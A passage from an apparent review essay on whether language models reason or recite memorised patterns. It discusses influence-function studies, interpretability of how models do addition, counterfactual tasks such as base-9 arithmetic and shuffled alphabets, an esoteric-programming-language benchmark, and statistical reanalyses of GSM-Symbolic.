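$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's prediction loss on the document, and $f$ measures how well the model predicts the answer. The last factor gives the direction in which training on the document pushes the parameters. The matrix $\mathbf{H}$ describes the curvature of the loss over all the training text, which determines how far the parameters move in response. The first factor converts that movement into a change in $f$. For models with billions of parameters, $\mathbf{H}$ is too large to compute, so the researchers used an approximation that considers only some of the parameters.

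Ruis and colleagues applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a simple equation. They then ranked 5 million pieces of the training text by their influence on each answer, including its written steps.

The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, they contained it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Absence from the training text cannot explain this, because results of individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions did occur elsewhere in the 5 million documents, in documents that had less influence.

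The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. One was JavaScript code that computes a slope as $(y_2-y_1)/(x_2-x_1)$. For the larger model, the 100 most influential documents for each of the 20 slope questions included some that gave this procedure in code or formulas. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent for factual questions and for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning.

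These results are evidence against the models retrieving stored answers to such questions, but they do not show that a model carries out the procedure in the document. Training on a page with a worked solution also makes the layout of such solutions more probable, and Ruis and colleagues found that some of the shared influence came from formatting. The researchers examined only a small sample of the training text, so rarer documents with the answers could have had more influence, though they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also did not study the later stage of training on instructions, and chose types of problem on which the models were at least 80% accurate.

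Frequency could still matter, even given these results. Pages that explain how to find a slope are common because schools teach it, but a model might have far fewer pages to learn an obscure calculation from. The number of examples of a procedure could then matter more than the number of times a particular problem appears. Ruis and colleagues allow for this, saying that they do not deny that reasoning in language models is brittle and depends on training statistics.

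### Inside a model that adds

GPT-J, the model with the large frequency gaps, is small enough for researchers to examine its calculations directly. Like other models of its type, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates that list through a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one token to another, and groups of artificial neurons then transform the result. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, which it converts into a probability.

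Researchers use causal interventions to find out what a component does. They change its activity and check whether the model's answer changes as they predicted. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) applied this method to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They used problems such as "226 − 68 =", where the model handles each number as a single token and has to answer without writing out any steps.

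In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads moved information about the numbers to the equals sign. Neurons in the second half of the network then raised the scores of possible answers. About 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough for nearly all of the model's accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues could describe 91% of these neurons with simple conditions. One neuron became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others became active when a single number in the problem met a condition, such as being even.

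For 36 + 59, suppose one group of neurons boosts the scores of answers from 90 to 99, another boosts answers ending in 5, and a third boosts odd answers. Each group boosts many wrong answers, but only 95 gets a boost from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Each condition covers many problems, including any that never appeared in the training text, so the mechanism isn't a table of sums. It also isn't the method taught in schools, in which every step follows from the one before.

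The researchers tested the explanation by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from 95% to about 66% on average for problems that met the condition, and fell less for other problems. Switching off several types that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy more, as one would expect if the answer came from many small contributions. However, the researchers had defined the types themselves, after looking for patterns that made sense to people. They also point out that a model that splits numbers into single digits might work differently, because the school method needs separate digits.

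### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark found a more orderly calculation in the same kind of model. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) covers GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they tested on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, each model represents a number $a$ by its position on a line and on four circles:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad (T=2,5,10,100)$$

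On the circle with period 10, adding 1 to a number moves its position by 36 degrees, so numbers with the same last digit share a position. On the circle with period 2, all even numbers are at one point and odd numbers are at the opposite point. A line and a single circle together make a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalised helix.

To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle. With 36 + 59, the angles in degrees are:

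| Period | 36 | 59 | Total, less full turns | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 180 | 180 | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 72 | 288 | 0 | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216 | 324 | 180 | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6 | 212.4 | 342 | it is 95 or 195 |

The line gives the approximate size of the sum, which rules out 195. The circle with period 100 would almost be enough by itself if the network were perfectly accurate, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, so that circle can determine the last digit despite small errors.

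To check whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum such as 12 + 59 and replaced the hidden state of the first number with one built from the helix for 36. This raised the model's score for 95, the answer to 36 + 59, by an average of 7.21 points at the most effective layer. Inserting the complete hidden state for 36 raised it by 8.34 points, while a polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no useful effect. Removing the helix from the hidden state reduced accuracy about as much as removing the whole state.

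Adding angles is a rule with variables of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn required, because the same operation works for any two numbers on the circles. They also required the structure to cause the behaviour, which the interventions address. But the rule has a narrow range. GPT-J represents numbers of 100 or more differently from smaller ones, and the helix explained division and multiplication by 1.5 less well than addition. Addition in base 9, which researchers have used to test unfamiliar arithmetic, would need a circle with period 9 to give the last digit.

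The evidence is also stronger for how GPT-J represents the numbers than for how it combines them. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for the sum appears at the equals sign, and they consider this compelling evidence of rotation. Some other process could also produce that helix. Earlier work on small networks had found two methods, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza", and Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the Clock method to GPT-J.

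The two accounts of GPT-J may partly describe the same mechanism. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be detecting one position on the circle with period 10, and a neuron that responds to sums from 90 to 99 could be detecting an arc of the circle with period 100. Examined individually, such neurons would appear to detect separate conditions. Nikankin and colleagues, however, regard periodic representations as only one part of a more complex mechanism.

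In 2025, Anthropic reported a similar division of work in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one path approximates the sum and a parallel path finds the last digit. For 36 + 59, the digits 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. If the approximate path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, only one of them, 95, ends in 5. A table with one entry for each pair of digits would be enough for the last-digit path, and it would work for numbers of any length.

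School addition also uses such a table, since children memorise that 6 + 9 makes 15. The method works for numbers of any length because children apply the table to each column and carry the 1. With two parallel paths and no carrying, the estimate would have to be accurate to within ten, even for numbers in the millions. Such a mechanism would combine a reliable rule for the last digit with an estimate that is accurate enough only for some sums.

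### Where frequency could enter

In Kantamneni and Tegmark's test of 10,000 sums, GPT-J got 80.5% right, while Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model of similar size, got 98.0%. With Llama's 200 errors, the accuracy gap between the most and least frequent tenths of first numbers could not exceed 20 points, and would reach 20 only if every error fell in the least frequent tenth. Large frequency gaps in two-digit addition are therefore partly due to the models being older.

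Both teams ran their main interventions on problems that the models got right, so the results explain success better than failure. Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B. On average, more neurons had conditions that matched the problems the model got wrong, but their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. These errors seem to occur because the relevant neurons contribute too weakly, which is closer to noisy reasoning than to a missing table entry.

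Training frequency could affect the strength of that support, or how precisely a model places each number on its circles. There is some evidence of this kind for facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* reports that GPT-J and OLMo-7B are more likely to represent a relation, such as that between a country and its capital, in a simple, linear form when the two terms often occur together in training. If numbers behave similarly, GPT-J could apply the same addition to common and rare numbers but start from a less accurate position for the rare ones. Replacing the hidden state of a rare number with its fitted helix should then make GPT-J as accurate on that number as on a common one.

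## Changed rules and rare programming languages

Unlike the studies of common and rare numbers, which kept the rule for addition the same, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of tasks that language models do well. Each counterfactual variant alters one assumption that people normally leave unstated, such as the use of base 10. Someone with a general procedure for the task should do about as well on the variant as on the original.

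In their notation, a task is a function $f_w$ that turns an input into an output under conditions $w$. For the sum 75 + 48, the conditions are the number base:

$$f_{\text{base 10}}(75,48)=123\qquad f_{\text{base 9}}(75,48)=134$$

Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so a carried 1 stands for nine in the column it came from. To add 75 and 48 in base 9, the solver starts with the right-hand column, where 5 + 8 is thirteen, or one nine and four left over. The solver writes 4 and carries 1. In the next column, 7 + 4 + 1 is twelve, or one nine and three left over, so the answer is 134. A model that answers 123 has added in base 10 despite the instruction.

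A model told to add in base 9 might still add in base 10 because it misunderstood the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question that also depends on the changed rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 18 is 20, so a model that answers 19 has not understood the rule. If a model passes this check but still adds in base 10, misunderstanding probably isn't the reason.

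### What happened to the scores

Wu and colleagues built eleven tasks covering arithmetic, programming, grammar, logic, spatial directions, drawing, music, chess and the card game SET. They tested four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2.

For programming, they invented a language called ThonPy. It is the same as Python except that it numbers the positions in a list from 1 instead of 0, so the item at position 4 of "qrstu" is "t" and not "u". In the chess task, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, and the model had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal. In SET, a player looks for three cards that are all the same or all different in each attribute, and the variant reversed this condition for one attribute. These are some of GPT-4's scores when the request included "Let's think step by step":

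| Task | Change | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out a program's output | Positions start at 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Finding the third card of a SET | One condition reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Naming a note in a famous tune | Another key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
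| Giving the coordinates of objects | North and south swapped | 98.0% | 71.0% | 100% |

GPT-4 always correctly identified where the swapped chess pieces started, but it scored only 53.6% when judging whether openings were legal with the pieces swapped. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would score about 50%, and chance alone could explain the difference.

### Whether the changed task is harder

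Wu and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty equal, but they acknowledge that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. A changed task can require an extra step, as when musicians recall a tune in its usual key and then transpose it. Similarly, a person who knows by heart that 5 + 8 is 13 must still convert the 13 to base 9. All the base 9 test sums also involved a carry, because Wu and colleagues kept only those whose answers differ from base 10. But carrying alone can't have been the obstacle, since GPT-4 got every base 10 sum right when it answered directly.

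Bases 8 and 9 make a fairer comparison, because both require the conversion. Base 8 is more common, mainly because programmers use it. When answering directly, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. The other three models also did better in base 8, though none scored above 23%. Base 16, which programmers also use, has five more digits to keep track of than base 11, but GPT-4 scored 63.0% in base 16 and 38.4% in base 11. As with shifts 2 and 3 in the cipher test, the model did better on the more common variant even though it takes no less work.

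Wu and colleagues see the same pattern in guitar chords, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4 did better with "drop D", a popular alternative tuning, than with the other altered tunings. But when it wrote out its steps, it got 31 of 120 chords right in drop D and 29 in the next best tuning.

The spatial task suggests that researchers can misjudge which variant is more common. PaLM 2's score rose from 84% to 95% when Wu and colleagues swapped north and south. They had treated a vertical axis that points down as the default because most image-processing software uses it. In several popular plotting programs the axis points up, and PaLM 2 may have seen more examples of that convention in training. Google has not published the training text, so nobody outside the company can check.

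### Signs of a general procedure

If GPT-4 had only recited base 10 answers, it would have scored zero in base 9, because the test left out every sum with the same answer in both bases. Its score of 38.6% therefore means it often applied the changed rule. Scores on most of the other changed tasks were also better than chance.

Solved examples in the prompt raised the scores much further. One example took GPT-4 from 60.2% to 97.3% in base 8, and sixteen took it to 88.4% in base 9. Wu and colleagues stress the remaining gap, since the gains were levelling off and GPT-4 was by then almost perfect in base 10. But the examples closed about four-fifths of the original gap in base 9, so most of it came from GPT-4 failing to use an ability it had. These results fit neither a rule with the base as a variable, which should not require sixteen examples, nor a store of base 10 answers, which the examples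 would not improve.

Wu and colleagues also found that scores under the usual and changed rules were correlated. Longer sums lowered both, and models that did well on the usual version of a task mostly did well on the changed one. They take this as a sign that some reasoning transfers between the two, and conclude that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum". The correlation is weak support for this, because longer sums are harder in any base and would lower both scores even if the model used unrelated procedures for each.

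A similar objection applies to Wu and colleagues' evidence for memorisation in the longer sums. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% on two-digit sums to 83.4% on four-digit sums in base 10, and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They suggest that accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 because GPT-4 had memorised the answers. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, too many for GPT-4 to have memorised most of the sums.

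Noisy reasoning can explain why accuracy in base 9 fell between two and four digits, without assuming that GPT-4 memorised answers. If GPT-4 gets each column right with probability $p$, then its two-digit accuracy gives $p^2 = 0.386$, so $p \approx 0.62$. The predicted four-digit accuracy is then $p^4 \approx 15\%$, almost exactly the actual score. Frequency could still explain why GPT-4 was so much less reliable per column in base 9 than in base 10, where the same calculation gives $p \approx 99\%$. The formula fails for bases 11 and 16, where four-digit accuracy fell to about 9% instead of the predicted 32% and 55%.

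### Alphabets in a different order

Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they suppose that people would also do worse under changed rules if rushed, and would cope given enough time. A dispute about letter puzzles offers a direct comparison. For example, most people say that if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", then "i j k l" should change to "i j k m".

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 university students. They reported that GPT-3, with no solved examples to learn from, beat the students' average on most types of puzzle, and they credited it with an ability to reason by analogy.

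The ordinary alphabet is one of the most familiar sequences in English text, so Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 263 people and three GPT models puzzles with altered alphabets. Some alphabets had 2 to 20 letters out of place, and others used symbols instead of letters. Each puzzle came with its alphabet written out. If "b" and "u" trade places, for example, the alphabet contains the run "s t b v". When the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, "q r s t" should become "q r s b". A solver who answers "q r s u" has used the ordinary alphabet.

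On the simplest puzzles, people stayed accurate with the new alphabets, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dropped sharply. The contrast was weaker on puzzles with added complications, such as doubled or reversed letters, because both people and models did badly on these puzzles even with the ordinary alphabet.

Unfamiliar symbols did not always make a test much harder for the models. In another of Webb's tests, the solver fills in the blank in a grid of digits. When Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols, the models' scores barely changed, as one would expect from a rule that works on any items. But when the blank was no longer always in the bottom right corner, the models' scores fell sharply, while people did as well as before. With the blank in that corner, a model can solve the puzzle by continuing the text, which its training prepared it to do.

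Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models are known to count badly. They repeated the test with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. This version used code to look up the positions of letters without being told to, and it did about as well as people. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

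Webb and colleagues told the plain version to give only the answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote a long chain of thought, so either the code or the written reasoning could have produced the gain. Testing a third version that wrote out its steps but could not run code would help to separate the two. The version with code also answered only 120 problems, too few to rule out a modest difference from human performance.

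In comprehension checks, Lewis and Mitchell asked the models which letter came just before or after a given one in the new alphabet, and the answers were mostly right. This raises another doubt about the counting explanation, because a puzzle that moves one letter forward by one place needs little more than this. Counting is a better explanation for puzzles that move two places, which Webb and colleagues also tested. GPT-4 without code did worse on these than on the one-place puzzles, and so did people.

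If Webb and colleagues are right, GPT-4 could work out that the last letter should move forward, but it needed help finding the resulting letter in an unfamiliar alphabet. Familiarity would then matter less for seeing the analogy than for carrying out the steps. This is compatible with Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion that the models lack the robustness of human analogy-making, since people managed the same shuffled alphabets without running code.

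### Five rarely used languages

Newer models faced a much larger change in Sharma and Chopra (2026), *EsoLang-Bench*. The benchmark uses five programming languages that hardly anyone uses for practical work:

- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them.
- Befunge-98 lays out a program on a grid, where it can run in four directions.
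- Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has functions but no variables.
- Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play.

Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems in four tiers of 20, from printing a greeting to classic algorithms. A program had to pass six tests to count as correct. They tried the problems on GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. To estimate how common each language is, they counted the projects tagged with its name on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The table gives the best result that any model achieved with any prompt:

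| Language | GitHub projects | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 80 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 5 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 9 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2 | 2.5% |

Python has from about 340 to over 60,000 times as many projects as each rare language. In the rare languages, models solved problems only from the easiest tier.

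The models always had a manual for the language. Adding three solved programs raised the average score by 0.8 percentage points, far less than examples had helped GPT-4 in base 9. Three other strategies used an interpreter, which runs the code. After a failed attempt, the model received the output and any error messages and could try again, up to five times. This feedback raised GPT-5.4's total from two problems to nine in Befunge-98 and from two to five in Brainfuck. Having another model criticise the code, or planning the program first, worked no better than interpreter feedback alone.

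The feedback included the expected outputs of the six tests that decided the score, so a model could have adjusted its program to fit them. But the models could not run their own experiments. With a general coding tool like the one GPT-4 had for the letter puzzles, a model could write a Python program that produces the Brainfuck code. The limit of 32,000 tokens per response may also have held the models back if it included their chain of thought.

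### Equal power, unequal work

All five languages are Turing-complete, so with enough memory they can express any computation that Python can. Sharma and Chopra argue from this that the problems remain solvable even though the languages are unfamiliar to the models. But Turing-completeness guarantees only that a correct program exists, and that program may be very long or hard to find.

One of the easiest problems, reading two integers and printing their sum, takes a single line of Python. In the benchmark's version of Brainfuck, a program reads one character at a time, so it must convert the characters into numbers and the result back into characters. A memory cell holds only 0 to 255, and the tests include 100 + 200 and −50 + −25, so the program must also handle minus signs and a sum too large for one cell. The two versions are not matched in difficulty, so frequency alone cannot account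 for the 89-point gap between Python and the best result in a rare language.

Sharma and Chopra say that the languages' strange design is a more important source of difficulty than their rarity. They still argue that difficulty alone can't explain scores this low, because AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made mathematical discoveries, and because models also do well in Rust, which is less common than Python. However, success in mathematics is little evidence of how hard it is to write Brainfuck. Rust is both more common than Brainfuck and much easier to program in, so we would expect good results whether rarity or difficulty explains the low scores. Sharma and Chopra accept that a causal claim would need a controlled experiment, for example with invented languages of equal complexity and different amounts of training on each.

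Among the five languages, rarity predicts the scores poorly. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has 86 projects, and solved nothing in Whitespace, which has 125. GPT-5.4's programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 usually ran but often did the wrong thing, while 70–100% of its attempts in the other three languages had invalid syntax. Sharma and Chopra attribute this difference in errors to Brainfuck and Befunge-98 being better represented, although Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Whitespace.

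The zero score for Whitespace may be partly due to the benchmark's interpreter. Models kept adding visible characters, such as an English introduction, and the interpreter rejected those programs, even though Sharma and Chopra themselves describe the language as ignoring visible characters. Some programs would still have failed if the interpreter had ignored these characters, because the spaces between stray words would count as commands.

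A cleaner experiment would shuffle the meanings of Brainfuck's eight commands. The new language would be exactly as hard to program in, but it would not be in any model's training data. ThonPy comes close to this for Python. On the 53 problems where the numbering of positions mattered, GPT-4 wrote correct programs 82.5% of the time in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy. The two versions take almost the same work to write, so this gap is better evidence of a frequency effect than the larger one in EsoLang-Bench, although it comes from a model three years older.

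## School mathematics problems with new names and numbers

Researchers at Apple changed only the names and numbers in school problems from GSM8K, keeping the rules the same, unlike in the base 9 and ThonPy tests. GSM8K is a popular public collection of word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The researchers were concerned about test-set contamination, which happens when a model's training text includes the test questions, so that the model may remember the answers.

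Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. In one template, a woman has $x$ building blocks, $y$ stuffed animals and $z$ stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to $t$ toys, and the model must work out how many balls were in the tube. The answer is always $t-x-y-z$:

| Version | Blocks | Animals | Rings | Total | Answer |
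|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| New | 71 | 47 | 30 | 238 | 90 |

Memorizing the answer 14 does not help a model solve the new version. The researchers generated 50 versions of each template, making 50 sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models, giving each one eight solved examples first and having it write out its steps.

### The reported drops

In the reported results, 22 of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

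Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some problems harder by adding clauses. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which brings the cost to $24. Another takes 25% off any bill over $10, for a final cost of $18. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

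| Model | Original | New version | One clause added | Two clauses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models imitate solution steps from their training text rather than reason logically. The drop in accuracy on new versions of the problems supports this only if the new versions are no harder than the originals and the drop is too large to be due to chance.

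The added clauses make the problems harder, so noisy reasoning would also lower the scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that accuracy seemed to fall faster than the number of steps rose. Gemma 2 9B kept 86% of its accuracy when one clause was added, but only 61% of that when a second was added. If the error rate per step were constant and each clause added the same number of steps, the two percentages would be similar, though the researchers acknowledge that a clause may add more than one step. Arithmetic errors can't account for the whole decline. On the hardest problems, 97.1% of the individual calculations in Gemma's answers were correct, so even a solution with eight calculations would have no arithmetic errors 79% of the time. But o1-preview showed no decline as clauses were added, so the result does not hold for language models in general.

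### A drop of four points

A score on 100 problems is only an estimate of how well a model does on problems of that kind. For a model that gets 90% right, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the score, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{100}}=0.03$$

or 3 percentage points. A drop of 4 points is therefore only 1.3 standard errors. Even if the second score were exact, chance would produce a difference at least that large nearly one time in five.

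Mirzadeh and colleagues nevertheless found statistically significant differences for most models, because they used a one-sample t-test. This test compares the average over the 50 new sets with the original score, which it treats as exact. Gemma 2 27B averaged 88.3% on the new sets, with a standard deviation of 2.56 points between sets. The standard error of that average is $2.56/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.36 points, so the drop of 3.7 points from the original 92% looks very large, at about ten standard errors.

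In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues report an objection from *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) that the original score also comes from a sample, so the test should compare two samples. The 92% score has a standard error of 2.7 points, and including it reduces Gemma's drop from ten standard errors to 1.35.

Using Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, Ivanova and colleagues found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions (Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and one version of Mistral 7B). Llama 3 8B did significantly better. The results for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B may come from mistakes in the published table, which gives each model exactly the same score and standard deviation on the new versions as its instruction-tuned counterpart. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026),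 in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the models and got different results for both. Gemma 7B fell from 48.0% to 47.7%, compared with a fall from 50.0% to 25.6% in the original table. Llama 3 8B fell by 7.6 points instead of rising by 13.6.

The evidence of a drop is somewhat stronger when the models are taken together. Ivanova and colleagues chose seven roughly independent models and found a significant overall decline ($p = 0.047$), but with another choice of seven the decline was not quite significant ($p = 0.078$). However, all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have easy numbers, every model would tend to do worse on the new ones.

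Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. In their view, a model that truly reasons and solves a problem once should always solve it again when only the names change, so its score should hardly vary. Gemma 2 9B solved some versions of the same problem and failed others. This is good evidence that it wasn't applying an exact rule, but a noisy reasoner would show the same pattern. It also doesn't show that the model had memorised the original problems, because answers can be inconsistent without any drop in the overall score.

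### Comparing each problem with its own versions

Fisher's test treats the original and new problems as unrelated, though each new problem shares a template with an original. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 originals right and 86 of 100 new versions, one for each original. If the two sets were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 4.6 points. Now suppose the results pair up like this:

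| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 85 | 5 |
| Original wrong | 1 | 9 |

Only the six pairs with different results contribute to the drop, and its standard error falls to 2.4 points. Pairing helps because a hard template lowers both scores, so its difficulty cancels out. But six pairs are very few, and six coin tosses would split five to one or more unevenly 22% of the time. More templates would also help. At 90% accuracy, using all 1,319 GSM8K test questions would reduce the standard error of the original score from 3 points to 0.8.

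Długosz and colleagues took the pairing into account with a mixed-effects logistic regression. They applied it to 20 of the original models, all openly available and with 2 to 27 billion parameters:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=\beta_0+\beta_1 V+u_t$$

$V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, so $\beta_1$ measures the effect of the change. The term $u_t$ gives each template its own difficulty. The regression was fitted 2,000 times, each time to templates drawn at random with replacement, to measure how much $\beta_1$ depended on the particular templates.

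Of the 20 models, 19 did worse on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The drop was significant at the 5% level for eight models. Twenty tests at that level would produce one false positive on average if no model were affected, so Długosz and colleagues also applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest $p$-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. Only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

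The other 19 models may also have been affected. Eight results were significant, compared with one expected by chance, although the tests share questions and so are less independent than this comparison assumes. Some real drop on the new versions is likely, but Phi-2 is the only individual model for which the data are strong enough to establish one.

### Larger numbers

Even a real drop in accuracy could mean that the new problems are harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the numbers close to the original ranges, but Długosz and colleagues found that the new numbers were significantly larger. In the toy template, the new total is always between 100 and 500, while the original was 62. Ivanova and colleagues used separate addition tests to predict that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the new ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer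 to the original. That 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it concerns only one template. For Llama 3 8B, the predicted difference was just 0.8 points.

Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in a problem by adding up their logarithms:

$$\gamma=\sum_{n}\log_{10} n$$

This comes to 5.1 for the original toy problem and 7.4 for the new version in the table. With $\gamma$ added to the regression, each extra unit multiplied Phi-3.5-mini's odds of a correct answer by 0.74, so the larger numbers in the new version would cut those odds roughly in half.

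With $\gamma$ included to account for larger numbers, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For two of these four, however, the estimate changed little. Gemma 2B's odds of success on the new versions, for example, were 0.42 times its odds on the originals before the adjustment and 0.49 times after it. Larger numbers therefore explain some of the drop, but less than one would infer from counting significant results. Larger numbers are also rarer in ordinary text, so $\gamma$ does not separate the effect of difficulty from that of number frequency.

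In another test, the models wrote a short Python program for each problem and a computer did the arithmetic. Larger numbers then no longer had a significant effect for any of the eight models. Phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions, which suggests that it could set up the new problems as well as the old ones and that its trouble had been with the arithmetic.

Five of the eight models showed no significant drop with any of four alternative prompts, two of which still left the arithmetic to the model. Długosz and colleagues conclude that two of these five, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, had probably relied on learned patterns when given the original prompt. But they had chosen these eight models because of their large drops in the first test. Some of those drops were probably large by chance and would have shrunk in a second test whatever the prompt.

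### Statements that change nothing

GSM-NoOp is a set of problems, each with an added statement that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Adding an irrelevant statement to the original problems lowered GPT-4o's score from 95% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 96% to 77.4% and Phi-3-mini's from 85% to 18.0%. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop in all 25 models. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that problems in the training text contain only the information needed, so the models have learned to turn every statement into an operation. They also put eight solved versions of the same question, without the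 irrelevant statement, in the prompt. Several models did no better, though some weaker ones improved considerably.

Perhaps the models reasonably assumed that a question would not mention something irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 judged the added statement irrelevant in only 117 of them. In one rejected problem, the added statement was that three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the number of points. The drop in accuracy was close to Apple's on the full set, but only 0 to 2 percentage points, and not significant, on the 117 problems.

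The filter may have made the test easier, because a statement that misleads a tested model may also mislead the model doing the filtering. Claude Opus, as a second judge, kept 36% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, but the drop was not significant among the problems it kept either. GPT-4o can evidently ignore many irrelevant statements, and its result is especially informative because Apple had tested the same model. The post cannot show how many of Apple's own statements were ambiguous, but the one about kiwis is not, since a small kiwi still counts as a kiwi.

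### Memorised problems and common problems

If the new versions were equally hard, the drop in accuracy would measure how much a model gained from having seen the exact original questions. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions, so its gain appears to be close to zero. Gemma 2 9B may have gained something, but it still solved 79.1% of the new problems, which did not exist when it was trained. Remembered answers can therefore explain only a small part of its success on the originals.

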